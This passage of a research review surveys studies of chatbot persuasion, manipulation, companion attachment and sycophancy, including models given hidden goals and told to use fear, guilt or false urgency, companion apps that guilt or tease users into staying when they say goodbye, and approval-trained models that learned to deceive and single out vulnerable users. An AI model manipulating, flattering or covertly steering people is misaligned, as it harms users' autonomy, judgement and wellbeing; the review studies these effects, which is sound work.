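The labels in the bookshop also seemed to fail, but the result is uncertain. They lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so they may have had no effect or may have helped a fair number of readers. Salvi and colleagues also ran the versions with labels and with hidden intent about two weeks after the other three, so people in those two versions weren't randomly assigned at the same time as people in the others.

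Other kinds of disclosure have worked better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure cards for a campaign chatbot that argued about a policy. One card disclosed that the chatbot was an AI, and another added that its purpose was to persuade and explained its practices. The extra information made the chatbot less persuasive and made people more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them. It also lowered their opinion of the campaign, which gives campaigns a reason to leave it out.

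In the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers used pictures of tissue samples to judge whether a patient had a disease, with help from an AI that made a consistent kind of mistake. Volunteers who had read a warning about AI errors picked up less of the AI's bias. Volunteers could check each piece of advice by comparing the amounts of dark and light cells in the picture.

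A warning may therefore work best when it gives people something to check or argue against. People who know that a chatbot is meant to change their mind can look for holes in its case. A warning that an autocomplete is biased may help less, because people still have to read each suggestion, which interrupts their own thinking before they can judge it. None of these studies compared the two situations directly, so this is a guess.

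Disclosure can also change people's opinion of a chatbot more than the chatbot's effect on them. The chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) secretly adapted to users' physiological signals. When the researchers revealed this halfway through, people rated it less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved didn't change. The disclosure always came at the same point, so the lower ratings might partly reflect boredom.

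Users can sometimes protect themselves by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price, when their instructions gently favoured it. In the paper's own test, a short request from the user, such as asking for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten openly available models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A table probably makes it harder for a model to leave out the alternatives. The test involved models rather than people, and the request only helps users who think to make it.

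### Persuading people in the open

Chatbots can also be very persuasive when they simply argue. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They instructed the models to persuade people of a particular position, and the conversations averaged nine minutes.

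The models moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to focus on facts and evidence. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument to fit the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than half a point.

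The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between the versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

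This looks more like ordinary persuasion than manipulation, except that many of the claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People who accept a false claim don't realize that the chatbot has misled them, even though they know it is arguing with them. But the false claims don't seem to be why the arguments worked, since another model became no more persuasive when the researchers explicitly told it to make up information.

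A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested manipulation more directly. The researchers had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which they had given a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into a risky fund. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt, creating false urgency or making people doubt their own perceptions. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone.

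In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of these tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet both versions changed people's opinions about equally, and more than the cards did. On the other topics, the model did more to strengthen people's existing investment preferences and to reverse their choice of supplement when instructed to manipulate them, but the instructions made no clear difference to whether people staked their own bonus money on an investment.

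Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded when it disparaged other people or groups. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues asked people for their impressions of the model, including how objective and how repetitive it seemed, but the answers don't show whether anyone had worked out its goal. So the experiment provides good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can change decisions, but little evidence of how many people noticed.

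Neither study found that persuasive tricks add much to an argument that already has plenty of facts. The bookshop results are a partial exception, since the models used less analytical language for the books they were promoting. Few facts can settle which novel someone will enjoy, so tone and selective enthusiasm may have more influence.

### From one session to everyday use

Most of this evidence comes from adults who were paid to take part in a single short session. The bookshop task took about 11 minutes and the first autocomplete task about six. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not choose to sit through fact-filled political discussions outside an experiment, so effects that depend on such discussions could be much rarer there.

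The stakes were also low. A poor choice of novel does little harm, and Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities in their experiment because causing real harm would have been unethical. People might examine a chatbot's advice more carefully before choosing a pension or a medicine. On the other hand, Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, while a real company could promote books it expected a reader to like.

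In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the model which choice or opinion to promote. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant strongly one-sided to see what such tools could do, and an ordinary assistant may be less biased. The neutral chatbot in the bookshop described sponsored and other books in much the same way. The experiments therefore show what a company or campaign could do with a chatbot more clearly than what chatbots do by default. They also leave out companion chatbots, whose users may trust them for emotional reasons.

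A much longer experiment found a far smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chatbot platform that subtly tried to persuade some of them over two months. The political views of the people it targeted hardly changed. They were slightly more inclined than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They trusted the platform as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, but were less willing to keep using it.

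The bookshop experiment found a large effect that few people noticed, while this one found very little effect and a faint suspicion. Several differences could explain this. Most people have no settled opinion about a novel they have never heard of, whereas many have held their political views for years and hear about politics from other sources every day. The persuasion on the platform was also deliberately restrained, and a subtler pitch had worked less well in the bookshop too.

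## How do companion chatbots influence the people attached to them?

Most chatbot experiments give people an assistant they have never used, but many companion users have known theirs for months and care about it. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that about half the users of Replika, a popular companion app, have a romantic relationship with their companion. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, which summarises work by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas, describes another study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

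Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs. People want to stay close to whoever they are attached to, feel distress when separated, go to them for comfort, and draw enough security from the bond to cope with the rest of life. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four. Many people worry that this bond makes users easier to influence.

### What users get from a companion

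People have good reasons to get attached to companion chatbots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which talking to a companion eased loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In one part of that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Other users report feeling happier, gaining insight without being judged, and having fewer suicidal thoughts.

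*Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 612 people in mainland China. In its statistical model, people whose attachment was one standard deviation (SD) stronger scored about 0.32 SD lower on loneliness and 0.41 SD higher on wellbeing. Lower loneliness and higher wellbeing were associated with more offline social activity, the opposite of what critics fear. But this was a single survey, so it can't show that attachment caused these differences. Contented people may bond more easily, and people whom a companion made miserable may have stopped using it. Month-long trials can test causation better.

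A report from the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) also describes reduced loneliness and better mood, but warns that the risks seem to fall mostly on heavy users, who are often already isolated. Some had symptoms resembling withdrawal when a service shut down.

### Human-like cues and invited confidences

*Relationship-seeking* is chatbot behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as claiming to have feelings, confiding in the user or showing an interest in their life. Companions also act as if they need care, so users may feel responsible for them.

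These cues could make a companion more persuasive if people are less wary of something that seems to like them, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people considered a fictional problem, about which they had no prior opinion, while an AI assistant argued against the experts' recommendation. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but making it warmer did not increase persuasion by raising trust. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which people changed their answers to general knowledge questions more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious mattered less.

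People confide partly because someone has confided in them. If a companion "admits" to feeling lonely, the user may share a worry of their own. The user then feels closer to the companion, and the software can store the worry and bring it up later. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an experiment by Komura and Nomura in which a chatbot's conversational style affected how socially present it seemed and some features of the language people used to talk about themselves, but other measures didn't differ.

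This is far from showing that companions can draw out secrets and use them to persuade. In the political conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, information about the person made the models only slightly more persuasive, although a companion may have much more information about its user than those models had.

Users can see the chatbot's warmth and remember what they confided in it. They could still not notice the effect on their judgement, but these studies provide no evidence about whether they do.

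### When the user says goodbye

Companies that earn money from subscriptions and advertising benefit when users stay longer, and their software can detect from a goodbye exactly when someone is about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

They then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app, for a total of 1,200 simulated farewells. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to delay the exit. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and is run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.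 If users of the other five say goodbye as often as people in the three data sets, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies keep people chatting by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table combines results from the audit and the experiment. The audit percentages add up to more than 100 because some replies used several tactics.

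| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
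| Pleads that it needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

All five replies kept people chatting longer. The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times, a figure that is so high because people hardly ever wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply extended the chat by about 80 seconds.

That reply was the hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, and it worked by making people curious. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated this test with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but enjoyment stayed at about 57. In the original experiment, anger also led people to send more messages objecting to or correcting the chatbot, but it didn't explain the extra time they spent. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. People rated these feelings only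 after the chat had ended, so some may have worked out afterwards why they had stayed.

Politeness may be another reason. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. People answered courteously in about 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. One person reassured the chatbot Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

Another 1,137 adults read a short exchange with one of the farewells, and on average they rated all five manipulative replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. The pleading and the restraint also made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the hint did not, even though it had kept people longest. These adults only read the exchange, so someone in the middle of a real conversation might notice less.

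### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy can also influence what people do outside the app. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post selected, the community had decided that the writer was. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

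In the most realistic experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 American adults spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right than people with the other chatbot, and about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change.

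They also rated the flattering chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's dispute, had similar results. Writing the replies in a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to people's judgements. Telling them that an AI had written the reply also made no significant difference, although they trusted it less than a reply they believed came from a person.

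Users seem to have trouble recognising sycophancy as a bias. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short political conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made opinions more extreme and more certain. Participants saw that chatbot as unbiased, but saw one that challenged them as highly biased. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used both a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and 12 said they noticed no difference.

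People can recognise sycophancy in a chatbot when asked the right questions. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones on questions about flattery and uncritical agreement. So people may see that a chatbot is agreeable without concluding that its advice is slanted.

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approves with one that disapproves but had no neutral group, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who used no chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then asked an AI for advice.

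The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 SD closer together than they would have without its advice. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. A more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but it didn't leave people further apart than having no chatbot did.

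Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something useful from a chatbot's advice and discount the flattery they expect. That seems plausible for investments, where a chatbot can supply facts the user lacks. When a user asks about a quarrel with a sister, the chatbot has only the user's account and may have little to add except approval.

### Why training on approval encourages flattery

Training on people's ratings can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose that raters compare a flattering reply with a candid one and prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. Developers commonly convert such choices into scores, so that the gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one reply to the other:

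score gap = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.405

They then adjust the model to produce replies with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If it has only these two replies to choose from, the best compromise is

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise about 58-fold. A model that used to flatter half the time would now flatter about 98% of the time, even though four in ten ratings favoured candour. Real training involves many kinds of replies and other goals, so this calculation only illustrates the direction of the pressure.

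In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from users simulated by language models. The trained models learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models still learned to identify and manipulate them, while behaving normally with everybody else. A company that tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation and deception, but not how often it does so in products.

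Newer evidence on the incentive to flatter users is mixed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same model. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the ordinary version scored 59.6% for accuracy, against 81.9% for a version instructed to put accuracy first. But in political discussions and writing tasks with about 400 people, users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. They rated two versions instructed to flatter no higher than the ordinary one.

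Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that extra sycophancy made their chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. They also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Together, these results suggest that people dislike a chatbot that contradicts them, but don't want much more flattery than ordinary models provide.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote the manipulative farewells into the companions' instructions, training rewarded them, or they emerged as a side effect. A language model could also have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction in its training data. Users would experience the same pressure in each case, but a company could remove a written instruction much more easily than a behavior the model had learned.

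### Chatbots and delusional beliefs

Some people have developed delusions during long, intense conversations with chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In their account, a user mentions a suspicion, perhaps that coworkers are plotting against them, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and says so. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its next one is likely to support the suspicion more strongly. A user who has withdrawn from other people has nobody to interrupt this loop.

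The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's. But both sides were language models instructed how to behave, and some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia. The simulation can't show that a real person's beliefs would change in the same way.

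The evidence from patients is mostly news reports and clinical anecdotes. Two researchers have seen similar patterns in people with emerging psychosis or mania in British clinics. These cases deserve attention, but people may also turn to a chatbot because they are becoming ill. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have become delusional anyway.

One part of the loop has some experimental support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a perfectly logical person can become too certain if a chatbot offers only examples that fit what they already believe. Suppose someone is trying to guess a rule that picks numbers from 1 to 100. They suspect it allows only even numbers, but it allows every number. If they believe the chatbot's examples are picked at random from the numbers the rule allows, each even number is twice as likely under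 their theory (1 in 50) as under the true rule (1 in 100). Five even numbers should therefore multiply the odds they give their theory over the true rule by 32. But the chatbot picked even numbers because the person had mentioned them, so the examples are not evidence about the rule.

In the paper's online experiment, people used a popular chatbot in its default form to help them discover a rule. They became more confident but got no closer to the answer. This shows how a chatbot's agreement can make people too sure of their answer to a puzzle, but clinical delusions are much harder to change than a wrong guess about numbers.

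### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

A good test of whether attachment makes people easier to persuade would measure how attached users are to a companion, have it argue for something unrelated to the relationship, and see whether the more attached users change their minds more. Lonely people might both bond faster and be easier to persuade for some other reason, so researchers would ideally also assign people at random to companions that encourage more or less attachment. None of the studies here reports such a test, though several come close to parts of it.

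De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint about one more thing worked equally well whether people had known Jessie for 5 minutes or 15. So this tactic doesn't depend on a bond, though 15 minutes is hardly long enough to form one. The researchers suggest that guilt might matter more in closer relationships.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 participants used an AI platform for four weeks, so that they would become familiar with it and trust it, before eight weeks of covert persuasion began. Targeted participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). A single open attempt on the same platform moved other people's views by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

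Knowing the chatbot for twelve weeks therefore didn't make people easy to persuade by subtle means. But it was a general-purpose chatbot, and familiarity with a useful tool is different from love for a companion. Everyone who had the open conversation also already knew the platform, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity made that conversation more persuasive.

In an experiment in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people talked with two AI agents, one that argued for a position and another that was supposedly listening alongside them. People's attitudes changed most when the second agent accepted the argument and the session had begun with an icebreaker. This is some evidence that a little rapport makes people easier to persuade, although seeing the other listener persuaded may have mattered more than the icebreaker.

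Other studies suggest that chatbots influence people through trust in their competence rather than through affection. Cheng and colleagues asked some participants how objective the adviser seemed and how close it seemed to the user. They single out objectivity because flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. *Just the Facts* (2026) asked people why a conversation with an AI had weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. Most mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. But people can be wrong about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were, and the study did find that trust in AI made some difference to how much the conversation weakened their belief.

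Attachment might still give a companion influence over decisions that involve the relationship itself, such as whether to log off, pay for a subscription or cancel plans with a friend. These decisions depend little on facts, and a wish not to hurt the companion could strongly affect them. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is looking for signs of growing attachment in court documents about alleged harm from chatbots. Such documents can show how a relationship developed over months, which a 15-minute experiment can't. But they cover only relationships that ended in a lawsuit, so they can't show how often attached users come to harm.

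## What changes in people after weeks of repeated use?

To learn how a relationship with a chatbot affects ordinary users, researchers have to assign them chatbots and follow them for weeks. The largest trials of this kind appear in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In spring 2025, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 talked to a chatbot once, then answered a follow-up survey after a month without it.

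In both trials, the researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged users to bond with it, whether it discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether it could remember earlier conversations. They paid participants. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session in the longer trial, 91% stayed to the end.

### Adjusting warmth from inside the model

To make a chatbot friendlier, Kirk and colleagues changed the numbers inside the model rather than instructing it to be friendly. Instructions are the simplest method, but they give only rough control, and a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool.

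A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. The researchers created one extra list, called a steering vector, and added it to the lists at layer 31 of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta:

new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. The researchers fitted the vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted it until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely.

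They then gave each person one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At positive doses, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user's life. At negative doses, it was formal and impersonal. Most of the paper's comparisons are between these warm and cold versions.

Steering the models seems to have worked. In a separate test with 297 people, ratings of warmth rose steadily as the steering got stronger, and the replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked a steered model to change its style halfway through a conversation, its warmth score changed by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that had only been given instructions fell by about four points.

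The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Over a slightly wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. People who used a warm version therefore probably got more agreement too, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

### Enjoying it less, missing it more

The table compares the warm and cold versions in the four-week trial. All measures use scales from 0 to 100.

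| What people reported | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
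| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. Their main measure of wanting, which they call separation distress, was the weekly question about sadness.

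In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk by 62%, to about 4 points. It would be natural to conclude that people got tired of the warm chatbots, but that accounts for slightly less than half of the change. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19:

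(0.17 + 0.19) × 19 sessions ≈ 7 points

Sadness, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. It rose somewhat faster with warmer versions, although that difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). People also felt less understood over the weeks, especially by the warm versions. In a good friendship, the initial excitement also fades, but people usually come to feel more understood.

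Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so it may have been more a reaction to that loss than a craving that built up steadily. Some people may also have been sorry to lose a paid daily routine, but that can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, since the pay was the same for both.

At the end of each trial, the researchers let people choose between finishing immediately and staying, unpaid, to say goodbye to their AI. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after four weeks as after a single session. But people were not randomly assigned to the two trials, and those who volunteer for a month of daily conversations may already be more inclined to say goodbye to a chatbot. Within the four-week trial, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions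 than to the cold ones.

In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute said of these results that people "sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". This goes a little further than the data, because the researchers scheduled the conversations, so participants couldn't choose how much to use the chatbot, and measured what people intended to do afterwards, not what they did.

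In a smaller trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group had used it again, and 6 were still using it. Of the 65 respondents from the word-game group, 40 had played the games again, and 26 were still playing them.

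So most people who try a companion chatbot at a researcher's request don't become strongly attached to it. People who download one by choice may respond differently, and a sample of 65 is too small to reveal much about a strong attachment that forms in, say, one user in fifty.

### The most appealing dose

People found the chatbot most engaging, and got most attached to it, at a warmth dose of 0.5. Both engagement and attachment were lower at the full dose of 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may simply be put off by a chatbot that describes its childhood.

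To find out where ordinary chatbots fall on this scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. The researchers note that this is close to 0.5, the dose that had the greatest effect. But they tested only five doses, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5.

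These results also matter for how companies train chatbots, because developers usually collect people's ratings of single conversations. In this trial, the warm versions' advantage was almost three times as large in the first conversation as in the last, so training on first impressions would favour more warmth than people turn out to enjoy. A company that adjusted its chatbot to maximise long-term engagement might settle on moderate warmth, but that level also produced the most attachment in this trial.

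The topic of conversation also mattered, in some respects more than the chatbot's personality. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, about three times the effect of using a warm version of the chatbot. They also became more comfortable confiding in the AI, and the gap between the two groups on this measure grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth.

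### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide people who respond strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each person's liking and wanting of the AI changed over time. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency.

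They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this last pattern. That is a difference in risk of

1 ÷ 23 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

or roughly 25% of people with a warm version compared with 21% of people with a cold one. For people who had a warm version and also discussed personal matters, the figure was one in 11, compared with people who had a cold version and discussed policy. Real companion apps combine warmth with personal conversation, so the second figure may be more relevant to them.

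The pattern depends only on the direction of two trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count, even if they never thought about the chatbot again. The figures of one in 23 and one in 11 are therefore not rates of addiction. About a fifth of people showed the pattern with a chatbot designed to be cold. The evidence for the one-in-23 figure is fairly weak. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in only one direction, and a standard two-sided test would give about 0.05.

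### Coming to see the AI as a friend, or as conscious

The largest effect in the trial was on how people saw their chatbot. On a scale from "tool" to "friend", the warm versions scored 14.5 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones, though on average people still placed their AI nearer to "tool". The gap between warm and cold versions was there after the first week and stayed about the same.

People's beliefs about AI in general also changed. At the end, the researchers asked whether AI assistants are actually conscious, have emotions, are aware of their own existence, and feel pain or pleasure. Most people still thought not, but those who had used a warm version for four weeks scored 4.9 points higher than those who had used a cold one. In the single-session trial, the difference was only 0.9 points and not significant.

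This may mean that the belief takes repeated exposure to form, but the timing of the questions could also explain it. People in the single-session trial answered these questions a month after their only conversation, while people in the longer trial answered right after their last one. A single conversation might have changed people's beliefs for a day or two, with the effect gone a month later.

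The warm versions talked day after day as if they had feelings, though nobody had set out to persuade these people that AI is conscious. The illusory truth effect suggests that repetition could make such claims more believable. The result is therefore a plausible example of undetected influence, but the researchers report no test of whether people noticed that their beliefs had changed. They did ask people whether they had become more or less likely to seek AI companionship. Comparing those answers with the measured change would be a useful test of awareness, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

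The trials may eventually help show whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. Each week, the chatbot also discussed moral dilemmas with people and talked to them about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues plan to publish those results separately.

### Wellbeing, and the trouble with heavy users

People who used a warm chatbot for four weeks became neither happier nor less lonely than people who used a cold one. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined wellbeing, depression and anxiety, was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, it was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects over a month. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time.

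People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. But compared with people who had a single session, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was a little better off, so the difference doesn't show that personal conversations did harm. The researchers suggest that these conversations may have taken up time that people could have spent on something more useful. This explanation is tentative because it depends on comparing two trials with different volunteers.

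*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, talk to a chatbot with a neutral voice or talk to one with a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Neither assignment significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

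People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence at the end of the study, though these associations were small. Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so the results can't show that heavy use caused the problems. Someone going through a lonely month may have more free evenings and talk to a chatbot for longer.

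Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. It isn't clear why, because everyone used ChatGPT and there was no comparison group that went without it.

Guingrich and Graziano compared people who used Replika with people who played word games, and found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships after three weeks. Only 155 people finished the trial, so it would have missed an effect of 0.3 SD about half the time. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. The researchers interpret this as a desire to connect with other people. But the questions were about wanting "company" or "someone" to talk to, so some people may have had Replika in mind.

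Few studies last longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, which the researchers' statistical model links to less contact with other people. The survey covers a far more realistic period than the trials, and its participants had chosen to use a companion. But almost two-thirds didn't return, and the researchers' statistical adjustment for this can't fully account for unmeasured reasons why people stopped answering or kept using the app. People may also turn to companions because they are losing friends.

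### What memory adds

In the four-week trial, some people's chatbots received summaries of all their earlier conversations. This memory had no significant effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their wellbeing, though they clearly noticed it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how well the AI remembered them at 84 with memory and 33 without it. Memory also made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, and made AI seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points.

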